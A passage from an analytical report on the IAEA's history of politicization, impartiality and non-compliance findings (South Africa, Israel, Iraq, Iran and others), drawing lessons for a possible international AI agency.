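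The kind of help an AI agency provides would matter as much as whether it provides any. Letting a health ministry use a model hosted on someone else's computers is closer to supplying medical isotopes than to supplying an enrichment plant, and the provider can withdraw access if the ministry misuses it. Handing over the model's weights, or the chips and training needed to build another, is closer to fuel-cycle aid. If Brown and Kaplow's result carries over to AI, an agency could offer hosted access fairly freely but should be much more careful about providing weights, chips or training.

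The newest intergovernmental body for AI leans toward promoting the technology. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. Eight more joined soon afterwards, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). The founders include Russia, Belarus, Brazil, Cuba, ten African countries and twelve Asian ones, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The United States is not among them. WAICO sits outside the UN system (Caixin Global, *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations*, 2026).

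According to the Chinese foreign ministry's summary of the agreement, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), WAICO is to promote international cooperation and global governance on AI, and to ensure that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The summary mentions no inspections, thresholds or penalties. In August the organization was still settling its leadership and governance, so its members could add some form of control later. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) had earlier said the planned body would help "fully unleash the unlimited potential of AI". Inspectors would sometimes have to tell members to wait, which would be awkward in an organization with that aim.

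### Wider use as a value

The IAEA's Statute is based on the assumption that more peaceful use of nuclear technology is good for the world. Many governments agree, but not all. Austria, which hosts the agency in Vienna, voted in 1978 against opening its only nuclear power plant and later wrote a ban on nuclear power into constitutional law. As a member, it helps pay for an organization that praises the "clean and precise solutions" of nuclear technology in its latest budget. Austrians who object to nuclear power may well consider the agency partisan.

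For AI, the assumption that wider use is good would be at least as contested. A government that hopes AI will bring medical knowledge to villages without a clinic has a strong case for wider use. People who fear for their jobs, or who think AI is advancing faster than anyone can make it safe, would not call an agency neutral if it had a legal duty to promote AI. The United States has added "innovation" to the name of its AI testing institute, which suggests that such bodies can take on a promotional role even without a treaty.

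An agency that stopped promoting AI would not be neutral either. Inspectors whose only job is to find danger get blamed when they miss one, but rarely when a useful system arrives two years late. They therefore have reason to treat a missed danger as much worse than a false alarm, while a promoter has reason to do the opposite. If one agency has both jobs, its staff must weigh these risks themselves, perhaps without telling anyone. Separate agencies would have to argue about them in front of the governments that fund them.

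## When has politics entered the IAEA's work?

The IAEA's Statute commits the agency to promoting nuclear technology, but governments have also brought in political aims that the Statute does not mention. Critics call it politicization when political aims or disputes enter work that an agency presents as technical. They use the word for anything from a quarrel over seating to pressure on an inspector, and the harm depends on where the politics enters. A vote to exclude a delegation from a conference does not make inspectors' measurements less accurate, but the measurements become unreliable if a government can make inspectors change a result.

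### South Africa's seat

South Africa held the African seat on the Board of Governors for the agency's first twenty years. The seat goes to the region's most advanced member in atomic technology, and few people doubted that this was South Africa, which processed uranium, ran a research reactor and had built a pilot enrichment plant. In June 1977 the Board gave the seat to Egypt instead. In December 1979 the General Conference, meeting in New Delhi, rejected the credentials of South Africa's delegation. Credentials are the papers in which a government names its delegates, and checking them is normally a formality.

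The objection to South Africa was over apartheid, and the method used against it came from the UN General Assembly. From 1970 to 1973 the Assembly rejected South Africa's credentials but let its delegates keep their places. In 1974 it suspended them from the Assembly against the opinion of the UN's legal counsel. *On the Degradation of the Constitutional Environment of the United Nations* calls the suspension "patently unconstitutional".

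South Africa's opponents also had a nuclear argument. The country had not joined the NPT, and it kept its enrichment plant closed to inspectors. The opponents were right to be suspicious, because by the time of the New Delhi vote the plant was making uranium for bombs. But the Statute allots the seat by technical standing and has no criterion for conduct. The Board set aside the technical criterion for a political reason, so its decision was not impartial, even though the reason was good.

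South Africa remained a member, and the IAEA kept inspecting the reactors it already had under safeguards. The agency also kept inspecting Taiwan's nuclear sites after Taiwan lost its membership in December 1971, when the Board recognized Beijing as the government of China. Those inspections continue under an agreement that also involves the United States. An AI agency might need a similar arrangement, because Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips and China would object to Taiwan joining.

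### Israel's credentials and the American walkout

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, an Iraqi research reactor under IAEA safeguards. Five days later the Board condemned the attack and asked the General Conference to consider suspending Israel. The U.S. Department of State's confidential report *Israel Escapes IAEA Suspension This Year* (December 1981) describes the bargaining that followed. Iraq wanted Israel expelled. The European Community proposed a compromise that would have cut off Israel's technical aid and increased Iraq's, using the agency's aid for political retaliation. The United States lobbied for weeks to assemble a blocking third of the votes, and warned that it would leave the conference and reconsider its membership in the agency if Israel were excluded.

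Iraq accepted a weaker measure than it had sought. The Conference voted 51 to 8, with 27 abstentions, to declare the strike an attack on the agency itself and to stop its aid to Israel, which had been worth about $145,000 in 1980. It also agreed to consider suspending Israel a year later if Israel had not complied with a Security Council resolution that, among other things, called on it to place its nuclear facilities under safeguards.

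By then Israel had invaded Lebanon, and delegates arrived in Vienna just after massacres in Beirut. On 24 September 1982 they held four votes on Israel's place at the Conference, and the president changed the result of one of them afterwards:

| Question | For | Against | Abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend Israel from the rights of membership | 43 | 27 | 16 | Fails, four votes short of two-thirds |
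| Reject Israel's credentials | 40 | 40 | 6 | Fails on a tie |
| Overturn the president's decision to count a late vote | 37 | 40 | 9 | Fails |
| Corrected count of the vote to reject Israel's credentials | 41 | 40 | 6 | Passes |
| Adopt the credentials report without Israel | 41 | 39 | 5 | Passes |

The fourth line is the same ballot as the second, with one late vote added. After the president had announced the tie, Madagascar's delegate said that he had been present and wanted to vote yes. The head of the agency's Legal Division advised counting his vote, arguing that a state should not lose its vote over a defect of form. According to the IAEA's *Record of the Two Hundred and Forty-Sixth Plenary Meeting* (1983), the president accepted this advice, although he acknowledged that the UN General Assembly allowed late votes only until the results were announced. France's delegate called the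 decision unprecedented, and the American delegate said that he was appalled by the legal adviser's opinion. Because the adviser belonged to the Secretariat, the dispute among governments now involved the agency's professional staff.

Suspending a member needs a two-thirds majority, while rejecting its credentials needs only a simple one. American diplomats had expected Iraq to try the credentials route in 1981. The morning debate on suspending Israel was mostly about the bombing of a safeguarded reactor, which is clearly the agency's business. In the afternoon, Iraq's delegate challenged Israel's credentials by citing its annexation of the Golan Heights and Jerusalem, and said Israel's case was no different from South Africa's. This challenge had less to do with the agency's work, but it succeeded because it needed fewer votes.

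The two sides disagreed about which of them was politicizing the agency. The IAEA's *Record of the Two Hundred and Forty-Fifth Plenary Meeting* (1983) shows that in the morning session, Israel's delegate said nothing could damage nonproliferation more than a politicized IAEA. Iraq's delegate replied that the Statute requires the agency to act in accordance with the purposes and principles of the United Nations, so judging an attack by those principles was part of its job. That was a fair reading of the Statute, but the majority did not apply the principles evenly. Iraq had invaded Iran two years earlier and the Soviet Union was fighting in Afghanistan, yet both kept their own credentials and voted against Israel's.

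The session closed at 6.45 that evening, so Israel lost its place only for the end of one afternoon, and it remained a member of the agency. The consequences were much larger. The British, American and Italian delegations walked out. In November Hans Blix, the Director General, told the UN General Assembly that the United States had curtailed its presence and suspended its payments, and that its return was "vitally important", according to the United Nations' *71st Plenary Meeting* (1982). The United States, the agency's largest contributor, came back early in 1983, after the agency had confirmed that Israel was still a full member. The IAEA recorded that when Iran proposed rejecting Israel's credentials again at that year's General Conference, the American delegate was present and supported a Nordic motion against the proposal.

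Inspectors kept working during the dispute. Blix reported in November that about 98% of nuclear power plants outside the nuclear-weapon states were under safeguards, the same share as in June. He also said that the agency had found no sign of diversion, but that finding covered 1981, before the walkout. The agency therefore kept its coverage, but these figures don't show whether inspections became less thorough. Inspections probably would have become less thorough if the United States had withheld its funding for several years.

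The political scientist Scheinman (1983), in *The IAEA*, warned soon afterwards that "extraneous political issues" had threatened the agency's integrity and undermined confidence in it. He thought safeguards had the most to lose if this continued. "Extraneous" is a useful test, and some arguments on both sides fail it. A strike on a safeguarded reactor is relevant to a body that runs safeguards, but the status of Jerusalem is not. Washington's wider aim was also extraneous. According to the State Department's report, it feared that suspension in Vienna would set a precedent for suspending Israel from the UN General Assembly.

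### Iraq and the forged documents

Governments gained a new way to influence the agency's findings after 1991, when inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons program alongside its declared nuclear activities. Blix concluded that an agency limited to what Iraq told it would be a "paper tiger". *IAEA Verification Activities* (Maslov and Ustinov, 2020) recounts that he asked the Board to let the agency use intelligence from member states, and proposed that two specialists working directly under him vet it. Western governments agreed, but many developing countries feared that the agency would end up serving other countries' intelligence services. The Board never settled whether members should share their intelligence, but by 1993 the Secretariat was collecting it.

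Intelligence can lead inspectors to a plant that a state has hidden, but it can also send them after a government's enemies or give them false evidence. Iraq was the hardest test of whether the agency could tell the difference.

Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 after the Security Council demanded access. The IAEA handled nuclear questions, while a separate UN commission looked for chemical and biological weapons and missiles. The United States said that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. As evidence, it said that Iraq had tried to buy high-strength aluminum tubes for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and had sought uranium from Africa. It gave the IAEA documents that described a sale by Niger.

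On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, Blix's successor at the IAEA, told the Security Council that his staff had made 218 inspections at 141 sites and found no evidence or plausible indication of a revived weapons program. They thought the tubes were probably for rockets. With help from outside experts, they had also concluded that the Niger documents were not authentic. One letter carried the name of a foreign minister who had left office more than ten years before its date.

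Nine days later Vice President Dick Cheney said on television that ElBaradei was wrong. The United States, Britain and their allies invaded on 20 March. They found no nuclear weapons program. In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, which the United States had set up to look for one, concluded that Iraq had ended its program in 1991.

The Iraq episode is the strongest evidence of the agency's independence. The United States, its largest contributor, wanted a different answer, had supplied much of the evidence and was about to go to war partly because of it. ElBaradei also had powerful governments on his side, since France, Germany, Russia and China all opposed the invasion and a finding that suited Washington would have angered them. But he relied on errors that anyone could check, such as a letter that named the wrong minister, and American investigators later confirmed his main conclusion.

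The agency's independence gave it no power to stop the war, and someone could have accepted its findings and still favored invading. President George W. Bush had said in October 2002 that the United States could not wait for a smoking gun that might come as a mushroom cloud. In terms of inductive risk, he thought missing a bomb would be far worse than a false alarm. Someone with that view might have supported an invasion even if an Iraqi bomb was very unlikely. That argument would have been openly about values, on which inspectors have no special authority. Cheney instead disputed the agency's factual findings, which were within the inspectors' expertise.

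The United States then opposed a third term for ElBaradei in 2005, but gave up after finding too little support among other governments. ElBaradei and the agency shared the Nobel Peace Prize later that year.

Maslov and Ustinov, two Russian diplomats writing in a personal capacity, describe a Russian proposal for handling such intelligence. The Secretariat would rely on outside information in its conclusions only if it was ready to defend that information in open discussion with member states. The Niger documents would have failed this test at once. But a genuine source inside a secret weapons program might also have to stay hidden, and a rule that exposed every informant would help a state with something to conceal. Western governments have dismissed the proposal as micromanagement. Russia has its own reasons for the proposal, but the two diplomats call the agency's staff honest and professional,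 so they are not trying to discredit inspection altogether.

An agency can also give in to pressure by publishing less, without falsifying anything. Olli Heinonen, who spent almost thirty years at the IAEA, argued in the Belfer Center's *IAEA* (2016) that the Secretariat should supply detailed facts and leave the decisions to governments. He complained that its reports on Iran had become less detailed. Whatever the cause, outsiders find a less detailed report harder to check and more easily suspect that someone has softened it.

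### Two Directors General and their backers

A government that wanted to influence the Secretariat would have good reason to start with the Director General, who appoints the senior staff and signs the reports. Yukiya Amano, a Japanese diplomat, won the post in 2009 with American support and the smallest majority the rules allowed. In an October 2009 cable, which WikiLeaks published the following year, diplomats at the American mission in Vienna reported that Amano had promised to be "solidly in the U.S. court on every key strategic decision", from senior appointments to the handling of Iran. They also reported him saying that he would need to make some concessions to developing countries.

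The cable is one side's account of private conversations before Amano took office. He may have been flattering his most powerful backer, and diplomats like to report home that they have influence. His later conduct suggests that he did not simply follow American wishes. After the United States abandoned its nuclear agreement with Iran in May 2018, his agency kept reporting that Iran was observing the limits. That September Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, told the UN General Assembly that the agency had done nothing about documents Israeli agents had taken from Tehran. According to Maslov and Ustinov, Amano answered that the agency took no information at face value and sent inspectors only where it needed them.

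None of this rules out less visible influence. If Amano followed American preferences when he chose senior staff, no inspection report would show it. Iran could also quote the cable to dispute any finding it disliked, even a correct one.

Rafael Grossi, who became the IAEA's Director General in 2019, created a different problem when he stood for UN Secretary-General in 2026 without leaving the agency. A candidate needs nine of the Security Council's fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. For months, the official responsible for reports on Iran therefore needed to avoid a veto from the United States, Russia or China, which disagreed about Iran.

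Governments objected to him for different reasons. According to the Albanian news site Albeu, Moscow thought his involvement in Ukraine exceeded his authority, and China reportedly had reservations about his closeness to Washington. Iran accused the agency of biased reporting under American and European influence. Iran has no veto, but it could hope that Russia and China agreed with it.

Grossi's candidacy created a conflict of interest, which he could have removed by stepping aside as Director General during the campaign. He said he treated every country alike, and the Statute bars him from taking instructions from governments. Those assurances could not remove the conflict, because a candidate can know what voters want to hear without being instructed.

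By early December 2026 the Security Council had held ten informal polls without choosing a secretary-general. In the tenth, on 30 November, seven members encouraged Grossi and eight, including three permanent members, discouraged him, according to the Associated Press report in Business Standard, *UN still hasn't agreed on next secretary-general as Dec 31 deadline nears*. In an earlier poll he had nine in favor and four against. Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates gained ground in the tenth poll, and two diplomats thought she was close to winning, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Ecuador’s Espinosa quits UN chief race as Nusseibeh gains ground*.

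The ballots are secret, so outsiders cannot match the three permanent members to the reported objections. The result also does not show how Grossi did his job. If he slanted his reports to win votes, the tactic did not work well, but an honest inspector could have lost the same votes.

### Zaporizhzhia

Russian forces seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in southern Ukraine, the largest in Europe, in March 2022. IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi led a team across the front line that September, and the agency has kept rotating teams of experts at the plant since. They report on explosions near the site, damage to buildings, staffing and the loss of outside power, which the plant needs to cool its fuel.

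The IAEA generally doesn't say who carried out attacks on Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. In April 2024, drones struck the plant, and one hit the dome of a reactor building. The agency confirmed the damage and condemned the attack as a serious danger to nuclear safety, but did not name an attacker. Russia blamed Ukraine, which denied responsibility.

Experts inside a plant can see where a drone landed much more easily than where it came from, so the agency often lacks the evidence to assign blame. It also has a practical reason not to accuse either side. Russia controls the gates and Ukraine controls the territory across the front, so the agency could lose its access by accusing either one. According to Albeu, Grossi's approach has helped secure several local ceasefires, during which workers repaired critical equipment.

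The agency's silence is impartial because it applies to both sides, but it still involves a value judgement. The agency has in effect decided that keeping experts at the plant matters more than telling the public who endangered it. That choice is defensible when a reactor accident could harm people on both sides of the front. Still, if one army does most of the damage, it benefits most from the silence.

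The IAEA also treats the Zaporizhzhya nuclear plant as Ukraine's. Its staff apply safeguards there under Ukraine's agreement, and in September 2022 its Board called on Russia to let the Ukrainian authorities regain full control. Governments on the Board took this political position by recorded vote, while the experts on site continued to describe what they saw. An AI agency might want the same division of roles after a cyberattack by AI agents, because its staff could establish what the agents did much sooner than anyone could learn who, if anyone, had ordered the attack.

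### Which episodes damaged impartiality?

The table sorts the episodes by where politics entered and whether the agency still treated states alike:

| Episode | Where politics entered | Effect on impartiality |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa, 1977 and 1979 | Board seat and credentials | Damaged, in the Board and the General Conference |
| Israel, 1982 | Credentials | Damaged, in the General Conference |
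| Iraq, 2002–2003 | Pressure on findings | Undamaged, since the agency resisted |
| Amano cable, 2009 | Leadership | Damaged in appearance |
| Grossi's candidacy, 2026 | Leadership | Damaged in appearance |
| Zaporizhzhia, since 2022 | Reporting in a war | Undamaged, though silence about blame is a value judgement |

All the proven damage came from governments voting in public, and none of it changed the inspectors' results. Delegates at the 1982 Conference could see a majority bend the rules, and the record lists how each country voted. The conclusion about the two Directors General is less certain, because if a Director General cut a line from a report to please a government, outsiders would probably see only the finished report.

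## Who decides that a state has broken the rules?

The governments on the IAEA's Board, not the agency's inspectors, decide whether a state has broken its safeguards agreement. They have found some states in non-compliance but not others whose undeclared work looked similar.

### From a discrepancy to a vote

Findlay (2015), in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*, traced how the agency handled eight cases, beginning with Iraq in 1991. Suppose inspectors find less uranium at a plant than its records show. The case can then go through five stages:

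1. The inspectors ask the plant's operator or a government official for an explanation, often on the spot.
2. If the answer doesn't satisfy them, they brief their superiors in Vienna. The Department of Safeguards can write to the state, ask for more information or request more access. It sometimes calls the extra access a "visit" to make it less politically sensitive.
3. The head of the department decides whether the case is strong enough to take to the Director General.
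4. The Director General can try to settle the matter with the state, and reports it to the Board if that fails.
5. The Board decides whether the facts amount to non-compliance. If it decides that they do, it calls on the state to put things right and reports the case to the Security Council.

Officials use their judgement at each of the first four stages. They have little choice, since an apparent loss of uranium may turn out to be a clerical error and the Board could not examine every such case. But the public rarely learns which cases the department dropped. The agency describes its difficulties with inspections in an annual Safeguards Implementation Report, which goes only to member states. Findlay recommends publishing it.

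On paper, Article XII.C of the Statute allows much less discretion, since it uses "shall" for every step from the inspectors' report to the Board's report to the Security Council. New Paradigms Forum's *More Iranian Safeguards Violations* argues that this makes reporting to the Council mandatory. But the Statute sets no deadline, so the Board can find a state in non-compliance and wait months before telling the Council.

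The standard safeguards agreement for NPT members also lets the Board report a state to the Council if it finds that the agency "is not able to verify" that the state has diverted nothing. Nobody has to prove that material went to a weapon, so the burden of proof falls on a state that keeps inspectors out.

### An undefined term

Governments have never agreed on what non-compliance means. *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* (Alvira 2026) points out that the word does not appear in the NPT or in safeguards agreements. The agency's glossary, which has no legal force, defines it as a state's violation of its obligations under its safeguards agreement. Taken literally, that covers both a form filed a week late and a secret enrichment plant. No one wants the Security Council to deal with late forms, so somebody has to decide how bad a breach must be before it counts. Calling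 a state "non-compliant" therefore both describes its conduct and condemns it, much as calling something "dangerous" does.

The Secretariat has tried to leave it to the Board to condemn states. In 2003 it decided that it no longer had to use the word "non-compliance" in its reports. Findlay approves, because the Board then has to take responsibility for the accusation. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of the Department of Safeguards, thinks the decision has caused confusion. He recounts in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (2009) that Iran later argued that the Board had no right to report it because the inspectors had never concluded that it was in non-compliance. The Secretariat had written that Iran was guilty of "breaches of its obligation to comply", which Goldschmidt considers the same as non-compliance.

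He proposed his own test, under which a state is in non-compliance if it deliberately hides nuclear material or activities, fails to declare them over a long period, obstructs inspectors, or builds a nuclear plant without telling the agency when it has agreed to give early notice. Findlay doubts that any definition would settle the marginal cases, in which the evidence is suspicious but not damning, and wants the Board to keep its flexibility. The drawbacks of that flexibility became clear in 2004 and 2005.

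### South Korea, Egypt and Iran

In 2004 South Korea told the agency about secret experiments at a state research institute, which officials said they had discovered while preparing the country's first declaration under the Additional Protocol. Scientists had enriched uranium with lasers, separated a little plutonium and made uranium metal, all without declaring it. The lasers produced only about 200 milligrams of enriched uranium, but some of it reached 77% enrichment. The Director General reported the case to the Board on 11 November. Fifteen days later the Board's chairman announced that members shared the Director General's "serious concern" and welcomed South Korea's cooperation, but the Board passed no resolution.

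Inspectors following up on scientific publications found that Egypt had failed to declare 67 kilograms of imported uranium tetrafluoride (a compound used to make uranium metal and enrichment feed), three kilograms of uranium metal and some fuel rods enriched to 10%. Egypt had also irradiated uranium and thorium and dissolved them in three laboratories that the agency did not know about. Some of this work dated back decades, but the dissolving experiments ran from 1990 to 2003. The Board received the report in February 2005 and again passed no resolution.

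Iran's secret program came to light after an opposition group identified two hidden sites in 2002. In November 2003 the Director General reported that Iran had concealed many aspects of its nuclear work. The Board did not act at once, mainly because Iran had just promised Britain, France and Germany that it would suspend enrichment and sign the Additional Protocol. The Europeans indicated that they would not seek to send the case to the Security Council if Iran kept its word. After the arrangement broke down in 2005, the Board found Iran in non-compliance on 24 September and reported the case to the Council on 4 February 2006.

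Libya makes a useful fourth case, because it had pursued a weapons program and then gave it up voluntarily in December 2003.

| | South Korea | Egypt | Libya | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the case began | The government came forward | Inspectors followed up publications | The government came forward | An opposition group exposed two sites |
| Secretariat's wording | Work it "failed to report" | "Failures" to report | "In breach of its obligation to comply" | "Breaches of its obligation to comply" |
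| Non-compliance finding | None | None | March 2004 | September 2005 |
| Report to the Security Council | None | None | March 2004, for information only | February 2006 |

The Secretariat's reports already used milder language about South Korea and Egypt than about Libya and Iran, although all four states had broken the same kind of agreement. The difference may have fairly reflected the evidence, but it shows that the Secretariat can influence a verdict through its wording without announcing one itself.

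### Double standards or real differences?

Critics say the IAEA favored an American ally. Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009) describes a state that secretly converted and enriched uranium over two decades and lied to inspectors about it, before identifying it as South Korea, not Iran. The comparison has some force, because Iran's enrichment experiments at the time had stayed well below the 77% that South Korea reached.

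Defenders of the Board point to three differences:

- **Scale.** Iran was building an industrial enrichment plant, while South Korea's scientists had worked with milligrams in a laboratory.
- **Concealment.** Goldschmidt saw no evidence in South Korea or Egypt of military involvement or of a policy of hiding things from the agency.
- **Cooperation.** Both governments opened their records and corrected their declarations.

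Goldschmidt shows that these differences, though real, are smaller than they look. The Board did not treat Iran's centrifuge tests as trivial, even though they used only 1.6 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride. South Korea had at first acted in ways that inspectors could interpret as concealment. Egypt had published some of its work but still had to declare it, since otherwise any state could protect a secret program by publishing a paper about it somewhere.

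Goldschmidt also thinks politics was a dominant factor in the South Korean decision. South Korea was then taking part in talks on North Korea's nuclear program, and a finding against it would have embarrassed its partners. The Board had also not yet ruled against Iran, whose violations were far more serious. When the Board considered Egypt's case, its members probably had the South Korean precedent in mind and did not want to put Egypt in the same category as Iran.

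Differences in scale and cooperation justify treating states differently after a finding, but they do not justify finding one state in breach and saying nothing about another. The Board had already made that distinction when it found Libya in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council "for information purposes only". It had handled Romania similarly in 1992, after the new government disclosed that the old dictatorship had secretly separated a tiny amount of plutonium. Libya was not penalized for being reported. The United States lifted sanctions on it, and by 2008 it had a seat on the Security Council.

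South Korea still had some reason to fear a report to the Security Council, because the Board cannot tell the Council how to respond. But the United States, South Korea's ally, could have vetoed a resolution against it. If the Board had treated South Korea and Egypt as it treated Libya, Iran would have lost its best example of unequal treatment. On this evidence, Iran deserved its finding of noncompliance, and the Board showed favoritism by being lenient with South Korea and Egypt.

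To prevent this, Goldschmidt suggested that whenever the Director General sends the Board a special report on one state, everyone should treat it as a report of non-compliance unless it states otherwise. Officials might then avoid writing special reports and mention awkward facts only in the restricted annual report. In February 2009 Goldschmidt thought this risk very low, but four months later he had reason to be less confident. In *The IAEA Reports on Egypt* (2009), he complained that inspectors had found particles of highly enriched uranium in Egypt in 2007 and that the Secretariat had waited until the report for 2008 to tell the Board. He thought the Secretariat seemed reluctant to report fully and promptly, though he did not accuse Egypt of hiding a weapons program.

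### Judging a whole state

The agency also needs judgement to decide where to look. Its older inspection rules worked plant by plant, so two reactors of the same type received much the same inspections wherever they were. Under the state-level concept, which the agency developed in the 2000s, the amount of inspection depends on an assessment of the state as a whole.

Analysts begin by listing the ways a particular state could obtain material for a bomb. A state with reactors but no plant to separate plutonium would have to build one secretly or buy the technology, so inspectors look for signs of either. The agency could treat two states with identical reactors differently because only one has chemists working on used fuel. According to Findlay, a team for each state compares that state's declarations with inspection results, satellite images, publications and intelligence from other governments.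 The agency then draws a yearly conclusion, which a separate "red team" occasionally checks.

This is a sensible way to spend a limited budget, and the old method had missed Iraq's secret program. But the new method replaces a rule that anyone could check with an assessment made largely in private.

Russia led the objections from 2012. It argued that member states had never approved the change, that officials' opinions of a state would replace uniform technical criteria, and that intelligence from hostile governments could influence the results. The Secretariat answered with a report in 2013 and a longer one in 2014. It said the concept gave inspectors no new legal powers. It also promised to tailor inspections using only six kinds of objective information:

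- the type of safeguards agreement and the agency's past conclusions about the state
- the state's nuclear plants and technical abilities
- the competence of its national accounting authority
- the agency's practical ability to use particular inspection methods there
- the state's cooperation with the agency
- the agency's experience of inspecting it

No item on the list concerns a state's alliances or form of government, which addresses Russia's worst fear. Inspectors can establish most of the items from records. Cooperation is harder to establish, because a state that refuses a request it considers illegal will still call itself cooperative, and the agency will disagree. Iran made this argument in 2026.

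Tariq Rauf once headed the agency's office for coordinating verification policy. In an interview with the PIR Center, a Russian think tank, he said that the Secretariat first promoted the broader approach as a way to save money on field inspections (Gevorgyan, 2026, *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure*). He thinks it became politicized because the agency began to rely partly on intelligence. A government might report that a country was shopping on the black market, but insist on remaining anonymous and forbid the agency to show the evidence to the accused country. Much of the support also came from the United States, whose weapons laboratories funded some of the work, so the approach became caught up in the rivalry with Russia.

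Rauf argues that the IAEA can use intelligence to justify asking a question but never to settle the answer, because it cannot verify intelligence independently. That slightly overstates the limit, since the agency showed in 2003 that the Niger documents were forged. His main point still holds, because the agency should not base a finding on evidence that the accused state has had no chance to see and rebut. An AI agency would face the same problem if a company's rival, or a rival's government, secretly reported that the company was hiding a model.

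### Iran since June 2025

All these disputes arose in the case of Iran. On 31 May 2025 the Secretariat completed a long report that the Board had requested the previous November. The report repeated old concerns about undeclared nuclear material and gaps in Iran's accounts, and described some of Iran's behavior as "contrary to its obligations", but did not say that Iran was in non-compliance. RUSI's *Implications of Strikes on Iran’s Nuclear Sites for IAEA Credibility* says the report also stated that the agency had "no credible indication of an ongoing, undeclared structured nuclear programme".

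On 12 June the Board adopted a resolution from the United States, Britain, France and Germany that found Iran in non-compliance. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and American aircraft struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. In early July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Iran and the agency agreed on new arrangements in September, but Iran declared them void after the three European governments brought back UN sanctions, as Israel National News' *IAEA chief warns Iran standoff nearing breaking point* recounts.

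By January 2026 inspectors had visited the 13 declared sites that escaped the bombing, but not Natanz, Fordow or Isfahan, the three main sites that had been hit. The agency's guidance calls for checking highly enriched uranium every month, but inspectors had not verified Iran's for at least seven months. *Standoff with Iran over inspections cannot go on forever, IAEA chief says* (Graham and Murphy, 2026) reports Grossi's warning that he could not continue for long without "having to declare them in non-compliance". Only the Board can make that declaration, and it had already done so the previous June. It is harder to believe that the Secretariat only supplies facts when its Director General talks as though the decision were his.

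The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in early 2026. One of President Donald Trump's main stated reasons was to deny Iran a nuclear weapon, according to AP's *Iran's highly enriched uranium likely is at the Isfahan site*. In April Grossi told the AP that most of the highly enriched uranium was probably still at Isfahan. A satellite image from 9 June 2025 showed a truck carrying 18 blue containers into a tunnel there. He called the location a best estimate because inspectors had not been able to check the containers or the agency's seals.

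In June 2026 the Board demanded full information about Iran's nuclear material and access to verify it. In its resolution, the Board said it "deeply regrets" that Iran had not remedied its non-compliance over the previous year (Anews, *IAEA board passes resolution demanding information on Irans uranium stocks*, 2026). Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, used the vote to call for a referral to the Security Council, which he said was "long overdue" (JNS, *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran nuclear reporting*).

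That month an interim agreement between Washington and Tehran also gave the agency a role supervising work on Iran's nuclear material. The two governments soon disagreed in public about whether inspectors could visit the bombed sites. Grossi dismissed this as a "war of words" and said of the inspections, "This is going to happen," according to Free Press Journal's *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume*. The inspections had not happened by 9 September, when the Board reported Iran to the Council.

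China, Russia and Iran issued a joint statement that the report "lacks a legal basis" and risked politicizing a technical matter, according to Davenport and Rostampour (2026), in *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*. The legal complaint is weak. The Board had found Iran in breach, the Statute requires it to report such findings, and the agency could no longer verify the uranium. The complaint about politics fits the voting record better:

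| Date | Decision on Iran | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2005 | Finds non-compliance | 22 | 1 | 12 |
| 4 February 2006 | Reports the case to the Security Council | 27 | 3 | 5 |
| 12 June 2025 | Finds non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| 20 November 2025 | Demands information and access | 19 | 3 | 12 |
| 10 June 2026 | Demands information and access | 21 | 3 | 10 |
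| 9 September 2026 | Reports the case to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

In votes on Iran, Russia and China abstained in September 2005, supported the report to the UN Security Council in 2006, and have opposed every resolution since June 2025. Their vote on 12 June 2025 came before the attacks on Iran, so the attacks cannot explain it. Russia and China blamed the crisis on the US withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear agreement, and their relations with the West had also become much worse, but neither reason has much to do with whether Iran had accounted for its uranium.

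The Security Council argued about whether to discuss the Iran case. On 27 October it adopted its agenda by 11 votes to 2, with Russia and China against and Pakistan and Somalia abstaining, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. Russia and China could not block the discussion because vetoes do not apply to procedural votes. Grossi told the Council that the IAEA still could not confirm that Iran had diverted no nuclear material, but had seen no sign of repairs at the bombed sites, according to RTTNews' *IAEA Calls For Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026).

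In January Grossi warned that he might one day have to admit he did not know where the uranium was. He admitted this on 18 November, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026). Inspectors were then working only at the Bushehr power plant. Kazem Gharibabadi, Iran's deputy foreign minister, said inspectors could not have access until Iran's conditions were met and the war ended for good. He suspected that they wanted to see the damaged sites to assess how well American weapons had worked.

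### Did the agency help to start a war?

Iranian leaders accuse the agency of complicity. RUSI recounts that in 2025 Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, blamed Grossi and his agency entirely for a "sordid state of affairs", while President Masoud Pezeshkian accused the agency of false reports. Before the June 2026 vote, Araghchi wrote to the governments on the Board that the attacks had come within a day after their last finding. Tehran Times' *IAEA board passes anti-Iran resolution despite objections* reports that he asked whether they were again providing "political cover" for an attack. Some critics outside Iran agree. Common Dreams' opinion article *How the US and Israel Used Rafael Grossi to Hijack the IAEA* claims that Grossi let the United States and Israel manufacture a pretext for war.

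The accusation of false reporting is the weakest. Darya Dolzikova notes in her RUSI analysis that the agency had raised the same concerns in many reports under several Directors General. She has criticized Grossi on other occasions, so she is not defending him out of habit. The Secretariat also reported that it had no credible indication of a current undeclared program, which it would hardly have done if it had wanted to justify an attack.

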